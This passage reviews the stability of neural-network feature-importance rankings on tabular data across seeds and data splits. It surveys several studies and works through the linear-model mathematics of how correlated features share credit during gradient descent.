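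On tabular data, the source of randomness seems to matter, and an experiment that varies only the batch order will probably understate the effect of retraining with a new seed. One possible reason is the learning rate, which was 0.001 for the MLPs and 0.1 for the image networks. One study in Jordan's summary found that data order matters less than starting weights when the learning rate is below its best value. Apicella and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also used the same starting weights for every pool that varied only the order or dropout, so those results could depend on those weights. One of their three tables holds 8 × 8 images of digits, with a column for each pixel.

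### Same labels, unrelated gradients

An explicit formula gives the classifier in the theorem of Black and colleagues, which has the same labels as a given classifier but almost arbitrary gradients. Let $H(x) = \mathrm{sign}\,h(x)$ be a classifier with labels 1 and −1, and let $g$ be any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function. It need not have anything to do with $h$. Write $d(x)$ for the distance from $x$ to the nearest point with the other label, and choose a strip width $\varepsilon$ and a small constant $c > 0$. The construction first shifts $g$ to the correct side of zero:

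$$\tilde g(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) - \inf g + c & \text{if } H(x) = 1,\\ g(x) - \sup g - c & \text{if } H(x) = -1.\end{cases}$$

It then shrinks the result towards zero near the decision boundary, so that the function has no jump there:

$$\hat h(x) = \tilde g(x)\cdot\min\!\left(1, \frac{2d(x)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The sign of $\hat h$ gives the same label as $H$ on both sides of the boundary. Farther than $\varepsilon/2$ from the boundary, $\hat h$ is $g$ plus a constant, so it has the same gradient as $g$.

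Suppose there are two features, the label is 1 exactly when $x_1 > 0$, and $g(x) = \sin x_2$. Away from the boundary, the new classifier's score is $\sin x_2 + 1 + c$ on the positive side and $\sin x_2 - 1 - c$ on the negative side, so the gradient on both sides is $(0, \cos x_2)$. A ranking by input gradient puts $x_2$ first and gives $x_1$ no importance, although $x_1$ alone decides the label. The score changes with $x_1$ only within the strip, where it is very steep, and a narrow enough strip contains hardly any rows.

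Training need not find such a classifier. Black and colleagues reason that models with identical predictions probably have similar loss. This holds for the error rate, which depends only on the labels, but networks usually train on a log loss, which depends on the scores, and the construction ignores the original classifier's scores. In the example, a row far from the boundary has a score of only $c$ whenever $\sin x_2 = -1$. That score is close to the decision threshold even though the row is easy to classify. The log loss penalises this, so gradient descent would tend to move away from this solution. Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on tabular data to measure how close trained networks come to the theorem's extreme.

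The result also doesn't cover every importance measure. Permutation importance based on the error rate uses only predicted labels. The two classifiers predict the same label for every possible row, including rows with a shuffled column, so their permutation importances are identical, with zero for $x_2$ and a large value for $x_1$. Their SHAP values are also identical if SHAP explains the predicted label, but can differ if it explains the score, as it more commonly does.

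### Four sources of variation

A global ranking from a retrained network can change for four reasons:

| Source | What to vary | What to hold fixed | New training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Starting weights, batch order, dropout | Training rows, rows explained, attribution samples | Yes |
| Data split | Training rows | Seed, rows explained, attribution samples | Yes |
| Rows explained | The rows whose attributions the average includes | One trained network, attribution samples | No |
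| Attribution method | Background rows and sampled feature sets, or shuffles | One trained network, rows explained | No |

A new random split changes both the training rows and the test rows, and the explained rows usually come from the test set. To separate the effects of changing the training rows and the explained rows, the experimenter can first set aside the rows to explain and then draw the different training sets from the rest.

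The attribution method's own error comes mostly from sampling, because exact Shapley values take too long to compute except on small tables. *Verified SHAP* (2026) offers provable bounds on the exact Shapley values of neural networks, tested on tables of 12 to 60 features and small networks with at most 64 units in a hidden layer. For larger networks, it is more practical to use the same sampled sets and background rows (SHAP's reference rows) for every network, as Brunet and colleagues did. This stops fresh sampling noise from adding to the differences between networks, though it doesn't make any single attribution more accurate.

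### A design that varies one source at a time

Summers and Dinneen give each source its own seed. If $S_1$ sets the starting weights, $S_2$ the batch order and $S_3$ the cuDNN mode, an experiment on starting weights uses the settings

$$(S_1, S_2, S_3) = (i, 1, 1), \qquad i = 1, \dots, R,$$

where $S_3 = 1$ turns the nondeterministic operations off and $R$ is the number of runs. Separate seeds need separate random number generators. If one generator supplies all the numbers in turn, a new seed for the starting weights also changes the batch order.

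For a feature ranking, the full procedure could look like this:

1. Choose the training rows, validation rows, rows to explain and background rows once, and save them.
2. Train twice with all seeds equal. If the two networks' predictions are not identical, something without a seed is still varying.
3. Vary the seed for the starting weights and train $R$ networks. Check that their accuracies are similar.
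4. Explain the same rows in every network with the same samples, and compare the rankings.
5. Explain one of the networks again with several new sets of samples, to see how much of the disagreement sampling alone could produce.

The result applies to one set of training rows, which may be unusual. Repeating the procedure on several sets shows how much this matters. Let $\hat I_k(s,d)$ be the importance of feature $k$ with seed $s$ and training rows $d$, and hold the rest fixed. Its variance has two parts:

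$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat I_k) = \mathbb{E}_d\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_s(\hat I_k \mid d)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}_d\bigl(\mathbb{E}_s[\hat I_k \mid d]\bigr).$$

To estimate how much of the variance in a feature's importance comes from the seed, one can compute the variance among networks trained on the same rows and average it over the sets of rows. To estimate how much comes from the rows, one can take the variance of the sets' mean importances and subtract $1/R$ of the seed variance, because a mean over $R$ networks still contains some seed noise. Five sets of rows with 20 seeds each require 100 networks, as many as one of Apicella and colleagues' pools.

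Variance can be split between the seed and the choice of training rows, but the number of unstable feature pairs cannot. Suppose the importances of two features differ on average by 1.5 units. The seed adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to this difference, and the choice of training rows adds independent noise of the same size. Either source alone puts the pair in the wrong order in 6.7% of runs, and both together in 14%. If a pair counts as unstable when its order is wrong in more than 10% of runs, this pair is stable when only one source varies and unstable when both do.

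### Twenty networks on the breast cancer data

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 MLPs with different seeds on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which have 569 rows and 30 features, and ranked the features of each network with KernelSHAP. They counted a pair of features as unstable if at least three of the 20 networks (more than 10%) put it in the less common order. Of the 435 pairs, 380 were unstable. The networks split 12 to 8 on whether the largest perimeter or the largest area of the cell nuclei, two closely correlated features, ranked higher.

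KernelSHAP's sampling could have caused some of this variation, so they also explained a single MLP 20 times, each time with new background rows.

| What varied | Unstable pairs (of 435) | Average share in the less common order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 MLPs | 380 (87%) | 0.28 |
| One MLP, 50 background rows | 47 (11%) | 0.03 |
| One MLP, 200 background rows | 18 (4%) | 0.02 |

Perimeter and area never changed order in the repeated explanations of the single network. Sampling noise therefore explains little of the instability among the 20 networks. The paper's ratio of model instability to sampling noise, about 8 to 1, compares pair counts (380 to 47), not variances. The control also used only one network, and the same noise would reorder more pairs in a network with more closely spaced importances.

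The control cannot show how much of the remaining instability comes from the seed. According to the paper's general description of its experiments, each seed also used a different split into training and test rows, and the section on neural networks doesn't describe any other arrangement. The 20 MLPs therefore very probably differed in their training rows and in the rows explained, as well as in their starting weights. The paper attributes the 12-to-8 split over perimeter and area to random initialisation, but this design cannot establish that. The 87% figure applies to redoing the whole analysis with a new split, so it probably overstates the effect of the seed alone.

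Caraker and colleagues tested how the split affects XGBoost, a tree ensemble. When each seed used a new split, 162 of the 435 pairs (37%) were unstable, compared with 102 (23%) when every seed used the same split. They attribute the difference to the changing test rows, but fixing the split also fixed the training rows, so either could be the cause. In a separate XGBoost test, 67 pairs were unstable when only the algorithm's internal random sampling varied, and 45 when only the training rows varied.

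These numbers can't be used to correct the MLP result. With a fixed split, the share of unstable pairs that remained might not be the same 63% (102 of 162), because pair counts don't divide into separate contributions from the split and the seed, and because the seed has a different role in the two kinds of model. XGBoost uses it to sample rows and columns for each tree. When Caraker and colleagues turned this sampling off, all 50 models gave identical rankings regardless of the seed. An MLP has no equivalent setting, because its weights have to start from different values.

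Experiments with a fixed split provide better evidence that the seed alone can change a neural network's attributions. Examples include those of Apicella and colleagues and the HELOC experiment of Ley and colleagues, in which only the starting weights differed. Such an experiment is missing for the breast cancer data. It would take little computation to train 20 small networks on one split and explain them on the same rows with the same background sample.

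## How far rankings move between runs on tabular data

In the breast cancer experiment, 87% of feature pairs were unstable. On other datasets, networks have produced almost the same ranking after every retraining. Published results range from fewer than one shared feature in the top five to a Spearman coefficient of 0.94. The studies ranked different things, measured agreement differently, and in some cases changed things other than the seed.

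### Explanations of single rows

For each of five tabular datasets, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks that differed only in the seed. They drew 24 of these and used input gradients to rank the features for each test row. For all 276 pairs of networks, they counted how many of the top five features the two networks shared on the same row. They repeated the experiment with networks that had the same seed but differed by one row of training data.

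| Dataset | Top-5 overlap: same row, new seed | Baseline: two different rows, one network | Same row, one training row changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Adult | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

The Adult dataset contains US census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. Seizure contains electrical recordings of the brain, Warfarin covers patients who need a dose of a blood thinner, and Taiwanese Credit covers credit-card customers who may default.

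The baseline shows how much overlap arises because some features rank high for nearly every row. On Adult, one network's explanations of two different people share 0.46 of their top five features, so part of the 0.83 overlap between seeds comes from features that are always near the top. On Seizure, two networks explaining the same recording agreed no better than one network explaining two different recordings (0.12 against 0.14). The small difference is weak evidence that they agreed less, because the baseline uses only 24 rows and was 0.09 in the experiment that changed a training row. Two unrelated rankings of Seizure's 178 columns would share 0.03 of their top five, so networks trained with different seeds still agreed more than chance would predict.

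The networks' predictions were much more alike. On Seizure they were about 98% accurate, and all 24 gave the same label for 94% of the test rows. German Credit is less clear because at least two networks disagreed on the label for 57% of the test rows, and networks that predict different outcomes for an applicant can be expected to rely on different features.

On all five tables, changing one training row altered the explanations less than changing the seed did. In Summers and Dinneen's image experiments, by contrast, changing one bit of one weight made predictions disagree as much as changing every source of randomness did. The result on tables fits Apicella and colleagues' finding that networks trained on tabular data tend to share more of their top features when they start from the same weights.

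### Rankings for whole models

The models in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* used 47 features to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies went by air or by truck or ship. Each model had 20 training runs, which gives 190 pairs of global SHAP rankings.

Over the full list of features, logistic regression was the most stable model, with an average Spearman coefficient of 0.92. The two tree ensembles, a random forest and gradient boosting, had averages of 0.76 to 0.79. For the top five features, though, the tree ensembles had average Jaccard indices of 0.76 and 0.80, compared with 0.38 for an MLP. The paper attributes the tree ensembles' lower full-list coefficients to their many features with almost no importance, whose order is mostly noise.

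Every run also used a new train/test split, a new sample of 100 test rows to explain and a new SHAP background. Logistic regression shows roughly how much these changes matter, because scikit-learn's standard version has a single best solution and a new seed alone would barely affect it. Its coefficient of 0.92 still corresponds to a typical standard deviation of about four places in a feature's rank. Some of the MLP's instability must have the same causes. The splits can't explain why the MLP did so much worse than the trees at the top of the list, because all the models shared them.

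The study trained three MLPs: one with a single hidden layer of two units, one with a single hidden layer of eight, and one with three hidden layers of 64 units each. It attributes the 0.38 to "the baseline MLP" without saying which one that is. It is very probably the two-unit network, which performed worst, because the conclusion mentions a small MLP with the weakest performance and the least dependable rankings. That network has only 99 weights and constants. Its test accuracy averaged 83.3% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, about twice what random variation in the 1,193 test rows would produce, and the paper suggests that some runs may have ended in poor solutions. The 0.38 therefore comes from comparing runs that did not all fit equally well, and it is a poor guide to MLPs of ordinary size.

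The study also checked whether the rankings described the models they came from. Replacing a model's top five features with values from other rows changed its predicted probabilities by 19.3 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for five random features. The SHAP ranking beat all 20 random orders in every run of every model. The study concludes that the disagreement reflects real differences between models. The test only partly supports this, because a ranking with a fair amount of sampling error would also easily beat a random one.

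In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement between seeds. They predicted the goal difference in about 5,400 matches from Europe's top five leagues, using 17 counts of events such as shots, passes and tackles. They trained an MLP with five seeds and ranked the features with DeepExplainer, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. The average Spearman coefficient between rankings on held-out matches was 0.909, which means a feature's rank typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 places across seeds. A random forest reached 0.990. The seed also changed the background data for SHAP, but the data split was probably fixed, because two other models in the study had exactly the same error with every seed.

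They then used the same networks, unchanged, to explain 17 matches played by a university team in Taiwan. The MLP's average coefficient fell to 0.231, with pairs of networks ranging from roughly 0 to 0.485, while the forest's stayed at 0.988.

Tsai and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that university football lacks a settled order of decisive events. But the networks were never trained on university results, so their disagreement can't show what decides university matches. More likely, training made the networks behave similarly on matches like those in the elite leagues but did little to constrain them on other matches. Random forests can differ less in this way because their predictions are always averages of results from the training data.

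*Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* (Yin, Lu and Mei, 2026) reports the highest figure, an average Spearman coefficient of 0.94 over 20 runs. Its network predicts which staff will leave, using 1,676 synthetic records with 40 features. All runs had the same seven features at the top. The coefficient covers only the top 20 features, so it is not directly comparable with one for a full ranking.

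This was probably a weaker test than training from scratch. The paper describes each run as "a reinitialized network retrained for 20 epochs from the early-stopping checkpoint" (an epoch is one pass through the training data). A network can't both start from new random weights and continue from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained weights. If the runs continued from the checkpoint, they all started with the same trained weights, and the 0.94 measures how far they drifted in 20 more epochs.

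Other results in the paper suggest that the ranking for this table is fairly stable. When Yin and colleagues retrained the network with four ways of compensating for the small number of leavers, the top-20 rankings had coefficients of at least 0.91 with one another. However, these networks may have shared their starting weights, since the paper lists only one seed for its main analysis. The top two features also differ widely in importance. Working overtime had a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.77 and the next feature 0.90, and neither value varied by more than 7% over the 20 runs, so the two features would hardly ever change places.

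### Similar predictions and high accuracy

On Seizure, networks with nearly identical predictions had very different explanations. A Bank of England staff working paper draws the same conclusion about credit data. Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, trained networks on one fixed split of the Taiwanese table. They varied the seed along with the number of training passes, the learning rate, the size of the hidden layer and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). For each pair of networks they calculated the mean absolute difference $D$ between their SHAP values and rescaled it to

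$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{D_{\max} - D}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}},$$

where $D_{\max}$ and $D_{\min}$ come from the least and most similar pairs. They did the same for predictions. After adjustment for differences in settings, the average similarity was 52.8 for explanations and 73.9 for predictions.

Each average is scaled by its own most extreme pair, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose the differences in predictions run from 0 to 0.10 and a typical pair differs by 0.026, which gives it a similarity of 74. If one badly trained network raises the largest difference to 0.20, the same pair scores 87, even though its networks haven't changed. The effect of the seed doesn't support the conclusion either, because a different seed lowered the similarity of explanations by 3.9 points and that of predictions by 8.3.

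Among Kumar and colleagues' networks with a test accuracy above 78%, the most recent repayment status ranked first in 34% and the customer's sex in about a tenth. But 77.9% of the customers in the table did not default, so a model that predicts "no default" for everyone would almost meet the cut-off, and some of these networks may have learned very little. In Black and colleagues' experiment on the same table, the networks were 82% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and shared 76% of their top five features.

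In another 34% of Kumar and colleagues' networks, recent repayment status was the *least* important feature. This would be strange if they ranked features by mean absolute SHAP value, but it would make sense if they ranked them by signed value, because a strong negative effect would then count as the lowest importance. In that case, part of the disagreement between networks is about the direction of the feature's effect, not its size.

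Accuracy was a poor guide to stability in the benchmark of Gan and colleagues, which used 100 random splits per table, although a higher accuracy cut-off would exclude networks that had learned little. The regression tables ranged from 71 rows with 4,088 features to more than 52,000 rows with 280 features, and the methods included several kinds of attribution for MLPs. The association between accuracy and stability across methods was significant for only two tables, and in one of these it was caused by a group of MLP methods with near-zero accuracy and stability. No method showed a significant association across tables after correction for multiple tests.

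A moderate association between accuracy and ranking stability could have escaped notice, because each table contributes only one point per method and the attribution methods that explain the same MLP all have the same accuracy. But the results of Black and colleagues, who changed only the seed, also suggest that higher accuracy does not go with more stable rankings. Seizure had the highest accuracy of their five tables and the lowest overlap between seeds. Warfarin had the lowest accuracy, about 69% with three possible doses, and an overlap of 0.67.

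### Why the results differ so much

| Data | Training rows | Features | What changed between runs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 7,950 | 178 | Seed | Top-5 overlap 0.12 |
| German Credit | 700 | 61 | Seed | Top-5 overlap 0.27 |
| Warfarin | Under 4,819 | 8 before encoding | Seed | Top-5 overlap 0.67 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 22,500 | 32 | Seed | Top-5 overlap 0.76 |
| Adult | 14,891 | 96 | Seed | Top-5 overlap 0.83 |
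| Freight, probably the two-unit MLP | 4,771 | 47 | Seed, split, rows explained, SHAP background | Top-5 Jaccard 0.38 |
| Football, elite matches | About 8,600 | 17 | Seed, SHAP background | Spearman 0.91 |
| Staff attrition | 1,340 | 40 | SHAP background, probably only part of the training | Spearman 0.94 on the top 20 |

The first five results are for single rows and the other three are for whole models. Some of the spread comes from the choice of measure. The freight MLP's Jaccard index of 0.38 corresponds to sharing about 55% of the top five features, which puts it between German Credit and Warfarin.

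Differences on single rows can also cancel out in a global ranking. Suppose a run's attributions for one feature deviate from the average over runs by an amount that is the same for all rows, with variance $\sigma_a^2$, plus an independent amount for each row, with variance $\sigma_b^2$. If the importance is a plain average over $n$ rows, its variance over runs is

$$\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}.$$

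With $\sigma_a = 1$ and $\sigma_b = 5$, the standard deviation is 5.1 for a single row, 1.6 for 17 rows and 1.1 for 100. This difference could explain why Black and colleagues found less agreement on some tables than the football study did, but neither study reports both single-row and global agreement for the same networks. It could also explain part of the drop on the university matches, since the elite ranking averaged over roughly 1,080 rows. Ranking the features on random sets of 17 elite matches could show how large that part is.

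The amount of data per feature may also explain why overlap differs between tables. German Credit has 11 training rows per column and Seizure has 45, and these two tables had the lowest overlap. Adult has about 155 and Taiwanese Credit about 700. With fewer rows per column, networks can more easily fit the data equally well while using different features. The attrition table has an agreement of 0.94 with only 34 rows per column, but this is weak evidence against the explanation if its networks all started from a trained checkpoint.

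Black and colleagues also used three hidden layers only for German Credit and Seizure, and one or two for the other tables. The German Credit network has about 25 weights per training row, while the Taiwanese one has about 14 training rows per weight. Depth alone doesn't seem to explain the low overlap, because Ley and colleagues used hidden layers of the same sizes on HELOC and found that 3.75 of the top five features matched. But they used SHAP, and input gradients may vary more.

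Feature scaling could also matter. In Adult and Taiwanese Credit, the numerical columns ran from 0 to 1, so a gradient measures the effect of moving across a column's whole range. In German Credit and Seizure, it measures the effect of moving one standard deviation. If a column has a few extreme values, its range covers many standard deviations, so scaling it from 0 to 1 gives it a large gradient in every network and for every row. That would raise both the agreement between seeds and the baseline, and Adult and Taiwanese Credit do have the two highest baselines. Warfarin's numerical columns were in standard deviations and it still reached 0.67, so scaling can't be the whole explanation. None of these studies tested sample size, depth and scaling separately, though this would be easy to do, for example by training the Adult network on 700 rows.

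The theory of the Rashomon set suggests that correlation between features explains the changes in ranking, and some of the results fit this. Seizure had the least agreement, and its features are readings from a brain recording, where neighbouring readings are probably closely correlated. In the freight data, 43 of the 47 features are one-hot columns for country and product group, with no category left out, so their variance inflation factors are infinite. In the attrition data, one category per variable was left out, which avoids this.

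Other results fit less well. Taiwanese Credit contains bill amounts for consecutive months, which are also closely correlated, yet networks trained on it shared most of their top features. The attrition data have three groups of features with correlations above 0.6 in absolute value, including age, total working years and years at the company. None of the studies varied the correlation between features while holding the number of rows, the network and the signal strength fixed. This is hard to do with real tables, but in simulated ones the experimenter can set $r$ directly.

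## How training divides credit between correlated features

The experiments on real tables did not separate the effect of correlation from the effects of other differences between datasets. In a linear model with two correlated features, the effect of correlation can be calculated directly. Gradient descent quickly fits the features' combined contribution but takes much longer to fit their individual contributions. If training stops before the individual contributions are fitted, the ranking still depends on the starting weights.

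### Two features in a linear model

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be standardised features with correlation $r$, and let the outcome be exactly $w_1^* x_1 + w_2^* x_2$. A linear model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and gradient descent with step size $\eta$ minimises half the mean squared error. If $e_k = w_k - w_k^*$ is the error in weight $k$, the two gradients are $e_1 + r e_2$ and $e_2 + r e_1$. Adding and subtracting the updates shows what one step does to the errors in the sum and the difference of the weights:

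$$e_1 + e_2 \;\to\; \bigl(1-\eta(1+r)\bigr)(e_1 + e_2), \qquad e_1 - e_2 \;\to\; \bigl(1-\eta(1-r)\bigr)(e_1 - e_2).$$

The loss therefore has curvature $1 + r$ along the sum of the weights and $1 - r$ along their difference. Moving some weight from one feature to the other changes a prediction by a multiple of $x_1 - x_2$, whose variance is $2 - 2r$. When $r = 0.98$, this variance is only 0.04, so the predictions hardly change and the gradient in that direction is small.

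With $r = 0.98$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each step multiplies the error in the sum by 0.802 and the error in the difference by 0.998. About 1% of the error in the sum is left after 20 steps, but 37% of the error in the difference is left after 500. With $r = 0.5$ and the same $\eta$, each step multiplies the error in the difference by 0.95, and less than a billionth of it is left after 500 steps.

Now suppose the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the starting weights are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The starting difference $D_0$ has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2} = 0.707$. After 500 steps the difference is

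$$D = 0.2 + 0.3675\,(D_0 - 0.2),$$

with a mean of 0.126 and a standard deviation of 0.260 over seeds. By then the weights add up to 1, so the larger weight is also the larger in absolute value. If the two features have the same distribution, a global SHAP ranking puts them in the same order as their absolute weights. The misordering probability is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.126}{0.260}\right) = 0.31,$$

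where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The flip rate is $2 \times 0.31 \times 0.69 = 0.43$.

For example, a run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) ends at (0.75, 0.25), and a run that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at (0.38, 0.62). The resulting feature rankings are opposite, but both runs explain at least 99.8% of the variance in the outcome. A user could not tell from their accuracy which one is closer to the true weights.

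The effect sets in abruptly as correlation rises:

| $r$ | Share of the initial error in the difference left after 500 steps | Misordering probability | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Under 0.0001% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.7% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.98 | 37% | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correlation at which this happens depends on how long training lasts, because the error in the difference takes about $1/(\eta(1-r))$ steps to fall to 37% of its initial value. At $r = 0.98$, doubling the training to 1,000 steps lowers the misordering probability to 0.035, and after 2,000 steps it is practically zero. With a smaller learning rate, the error shrinks more slowly. Apicella and colleagues trained their MLPs on Waveform for about 11,300 updates with a learning rate of 0.001. With those settings, plain gradient descent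 on a linear model would leave 80% of the initial error in the difference at $r = 0.98$.

A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic for a small table. If the starting weights in each layer of an MLP have variance 2 divided by the layer's number of inputs, the slope of the untrained network's output in each feature has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$ for $n$ features. That is 0.5 for 8 features and 0.29 for HELOC's 23. Using 0.29 instead of 0.5 in the example lowers the misordering probability from 0.31 to 0.20.

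### How long the starting weights matter

A linear model trained to convergence ends with the same weights for every seed, unless some features are exactly collinear or there are more features than rows. In real data the outcome also contains noise, and the common end point is the least-squares fit to that particular table. Its accuracy depends on correlation too. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $n$ rows, the fitted difference between the two weights has a variance of about

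$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-r)}$$

over tables from the same source. With 500 rows, $\sigma = 1$ and $r = 0.98$, the standard deviation is 0.45, so about a third of such tables would give the two features the wrong order. Retraining with new seeds would not reveal this problem, because on any one table all the seeds would agree.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved the training of a linear model for any number of features. They split the weights into independent directions, each with its own curvature $\lambda_i$. For two features these are the sum and the difference. If $z_i$ is the weight along direction $i$ and $\bar z_i$ its true value, the error at time $t$ is

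$$\bar z_i - z_i(t) = \bigl(\bar z_i - z_i(0)\bigr)e^{-\lambda_i t/\tau} - \frac{\tilde\epsilon_i}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}\bigl(1 - e^{-\lambda_i t/\tau}\bigr),$$

where $\tau$ is inversely proportional to the learning rate and $\tilde\epsilon_i$ comes from the noise in the outcomes. As training goes on, the influence of the starting weight $z_i(0)$ shrinks and that of the noise grows. Both changes are slowest where the curvature is smallest, and the noise ends up largest there.

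Stopping early often improves predictions on new rows, because the model has not yet fitted the noise in the directions of low curvature. But it also makes the ranking less stable, because the starting weights still matter in those directions. Advani and Saxe recommend combining early stopping with small starting weights, which would also make the ranking more stable. If the starting weights in the two-feature example had a standard deviation of 0.05, the probability of misordering the features after 500 steps would be below one in a million.

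The gradient is always zero along directions with zero curvature, so the weights keep their starting values along them however long training lasts. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace. If one column is an exact copy of another, the difference between their weights is frozen. If there are more features than rows, the number of frozen directions is at least the number of features minus the number of rows. The smallest regression table in the benchmark of Gan and colleagues has 71 rows and 4,088 features, so a linear model of it would have at least 4,017 frozen directions.

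One-hot encoding produces a frozen direction in ordinary tables. The four columns of a four-valued category add up to 1, so adding 0.3 to all their weights and subtracting 0.3 from the model's constant leaves every prediction unchanged. One run might end with weights of 0.45, 0.25, 0.05 and −0.15, and another with 0.15, −0.05, −0.25 and −0.45. The two models make identical predictions, but when the columns are ranked by absolute weight, the first and fourth swap first and third place. Leaving out one of the four columns prevents this, but the freight study kept a column for every category.

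### What changes with a hidden layer

Part of this argument carries over exactly to an MLP. The gradient for the weight from feature $k$ to hidden unit $h$ is the average over rows of $g_h x_k$, where $g_h$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's input. The gradient for the difference between the unit's two weights is the average of $g_h(x_1 - x_2)$. With $r = 0.98$, the standard deviation of $x_1 - x_2$ is 0.2, compared with 1.99 for $x_1 + x_2$. Training therefore does little to determine how each first-layer unit divides its weight between the two features. If the features are exact copies, the two weights always have the same gradient, and training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) never changes their difference. This is true even of optimisers that rescale the step for each weight separately, such as Adam, because equal gradients produce equal updates.

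The formula for the misordering probability does not carry over. With one hidden layer, the network's slope in $x_1$ minus its slope in $x_2$ is

$$\sum_{h\ \text{active}} v_h\,(w_{1h} - w_{2h}),$$

where $v_h$ is the weight from unit $h$ to the output. Training changes the output weights and the set of units that are active for a given row. Even if all the differences $w_{1h} - w_{2h}$ stayed at their starting values, the network would combine them in new proportions.

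An MLP can also have many solutions that fit the training rows equally well, so longer training need not bring different seeds to the same one. Advani and Saxe analysed a network that trains only its output weights and keeps its random first layer fixed, which makes it a linear model of the hidden units. If there are more hidden units than training rows, training leaves the output weights unchanged in some directions. With 1,000 hidden units and German Credit's 700 training rows, there would be at least 300 such directions.

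Whether something similar holds when all the layers train is less clear. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) assumes that the final weights have the form

$$\theta = \theta^*_{\mathcal M} + \theta_{0\,\mathcal M^\perp},$$

a learned part in some subspace $\mathcal M$ plus an untouched remainder of the starting weights. The paper calls its assumptions strong. In deep networks without nonlinear functions, Advani and Saxe showed that a subspace without learning exists, under a simplification that treats the layers separately. For ordinary networks its existence is a conjecture. This line of work also measured prediction error, not the division of credit between features.

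The scale of the starting weights probably matters in networks too. *When Representations Align* (2024) derives, in a simplified model of training, that randomness from the starting weights disappears from a network's internal representation when those weights are small. It persists in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move during training and the network behaves like a linear model of random features. This suggests that smaller starting weights would make rankings of correlated features more stable. The experiments on tables described so far did not vary this scale, so the effect on rankings is untested.

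Weight decay has two opposing effects. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the linear model's loss raises the curvature along the difference from $1 - r$ to $1 - r + \lambda$, so the starting weights matter for less time. It also pulls the two weights together. With $r = 0.98$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, 22% of the initial error in the difference is left after 500 steps instead of 37%. But the difference now converges to

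$$0.2 \times \frac{1-r}{1-r+\lambda} = 0.13$$

instead of 0.2. On balance the misordering probability falls from 0.31 to 0.26. At convergence it is zero, although the smaller gap leaves the order more exposed to any other source of variation, such as new training rows.

Weight decay shrinks the weights to zero along directions where changing them doesn't affect the training loss. For two exact copies of a feature, this removes the difference between their weights, so they end up equal. *Minnorm training* (2018) used an algorithm with this effect on deep linear networks trained on too few rows to determine their weights, and the final test error no longer depended on the scale of the starting weights. With nonlinear hidden units, a small penalty doesn't make the loss convex, so different seeds can still lead to different solutions.

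### Features learned early

Classification slows the division of credit further. The usual log loss weights each row's gradient by the gap between the predicted probability and the true label. A row whose true class has a predicted probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5, and a row at 0.98 gets 0.02. Once a network classifies most rows correctly and confidently, little gradient remains to correct anything else, including how credit is divided.

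For two correlated features in logistic regression, the curvature of the loss along the difference between their weights is approximately $(1-r)$ times the average of $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the predicted probability. This average is at most 0.25. If it is 0.1, then with $r = 0.98$ and $\eta = 0.1$ each step near the solution removes only 0.02% of the error in the difference. After 500 steps, 90% of the error remains. Reducing it to 37% takes 5,000 steps, compared with 500 for squared loss.

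*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a broader version of this effect. In its analysis, a feature that is informative in more rows slows the learning of a feature that is informative in fewer. In one experiment, the researchers modified images of cats and dogs so that light intensity also revealed the class. The network learned light intensity instead of the finer details, such as whiskers, that would have identified the animals in unmodified images.

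*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example with two features. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a line could separate the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, even though it was still informative.

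In these examples the data determine which feature the network learns first, so every seed could give the same ranking. Starvation makes a ranking depend on the seed only if two features are about equally easy to learn and the starting weights decide which one gets ahead. *Random Feature Amplification* (2022) proves a result of this kind for single hidden units in a two-layer network trained on clustered data. A unit that happens to start slightly aligned with one cluster becomes strongly aligned with it. But a wide network has units that start near each cluster, and their differences can average out, so the theorem doesn't show that the whole network would favour different features with different seeds.

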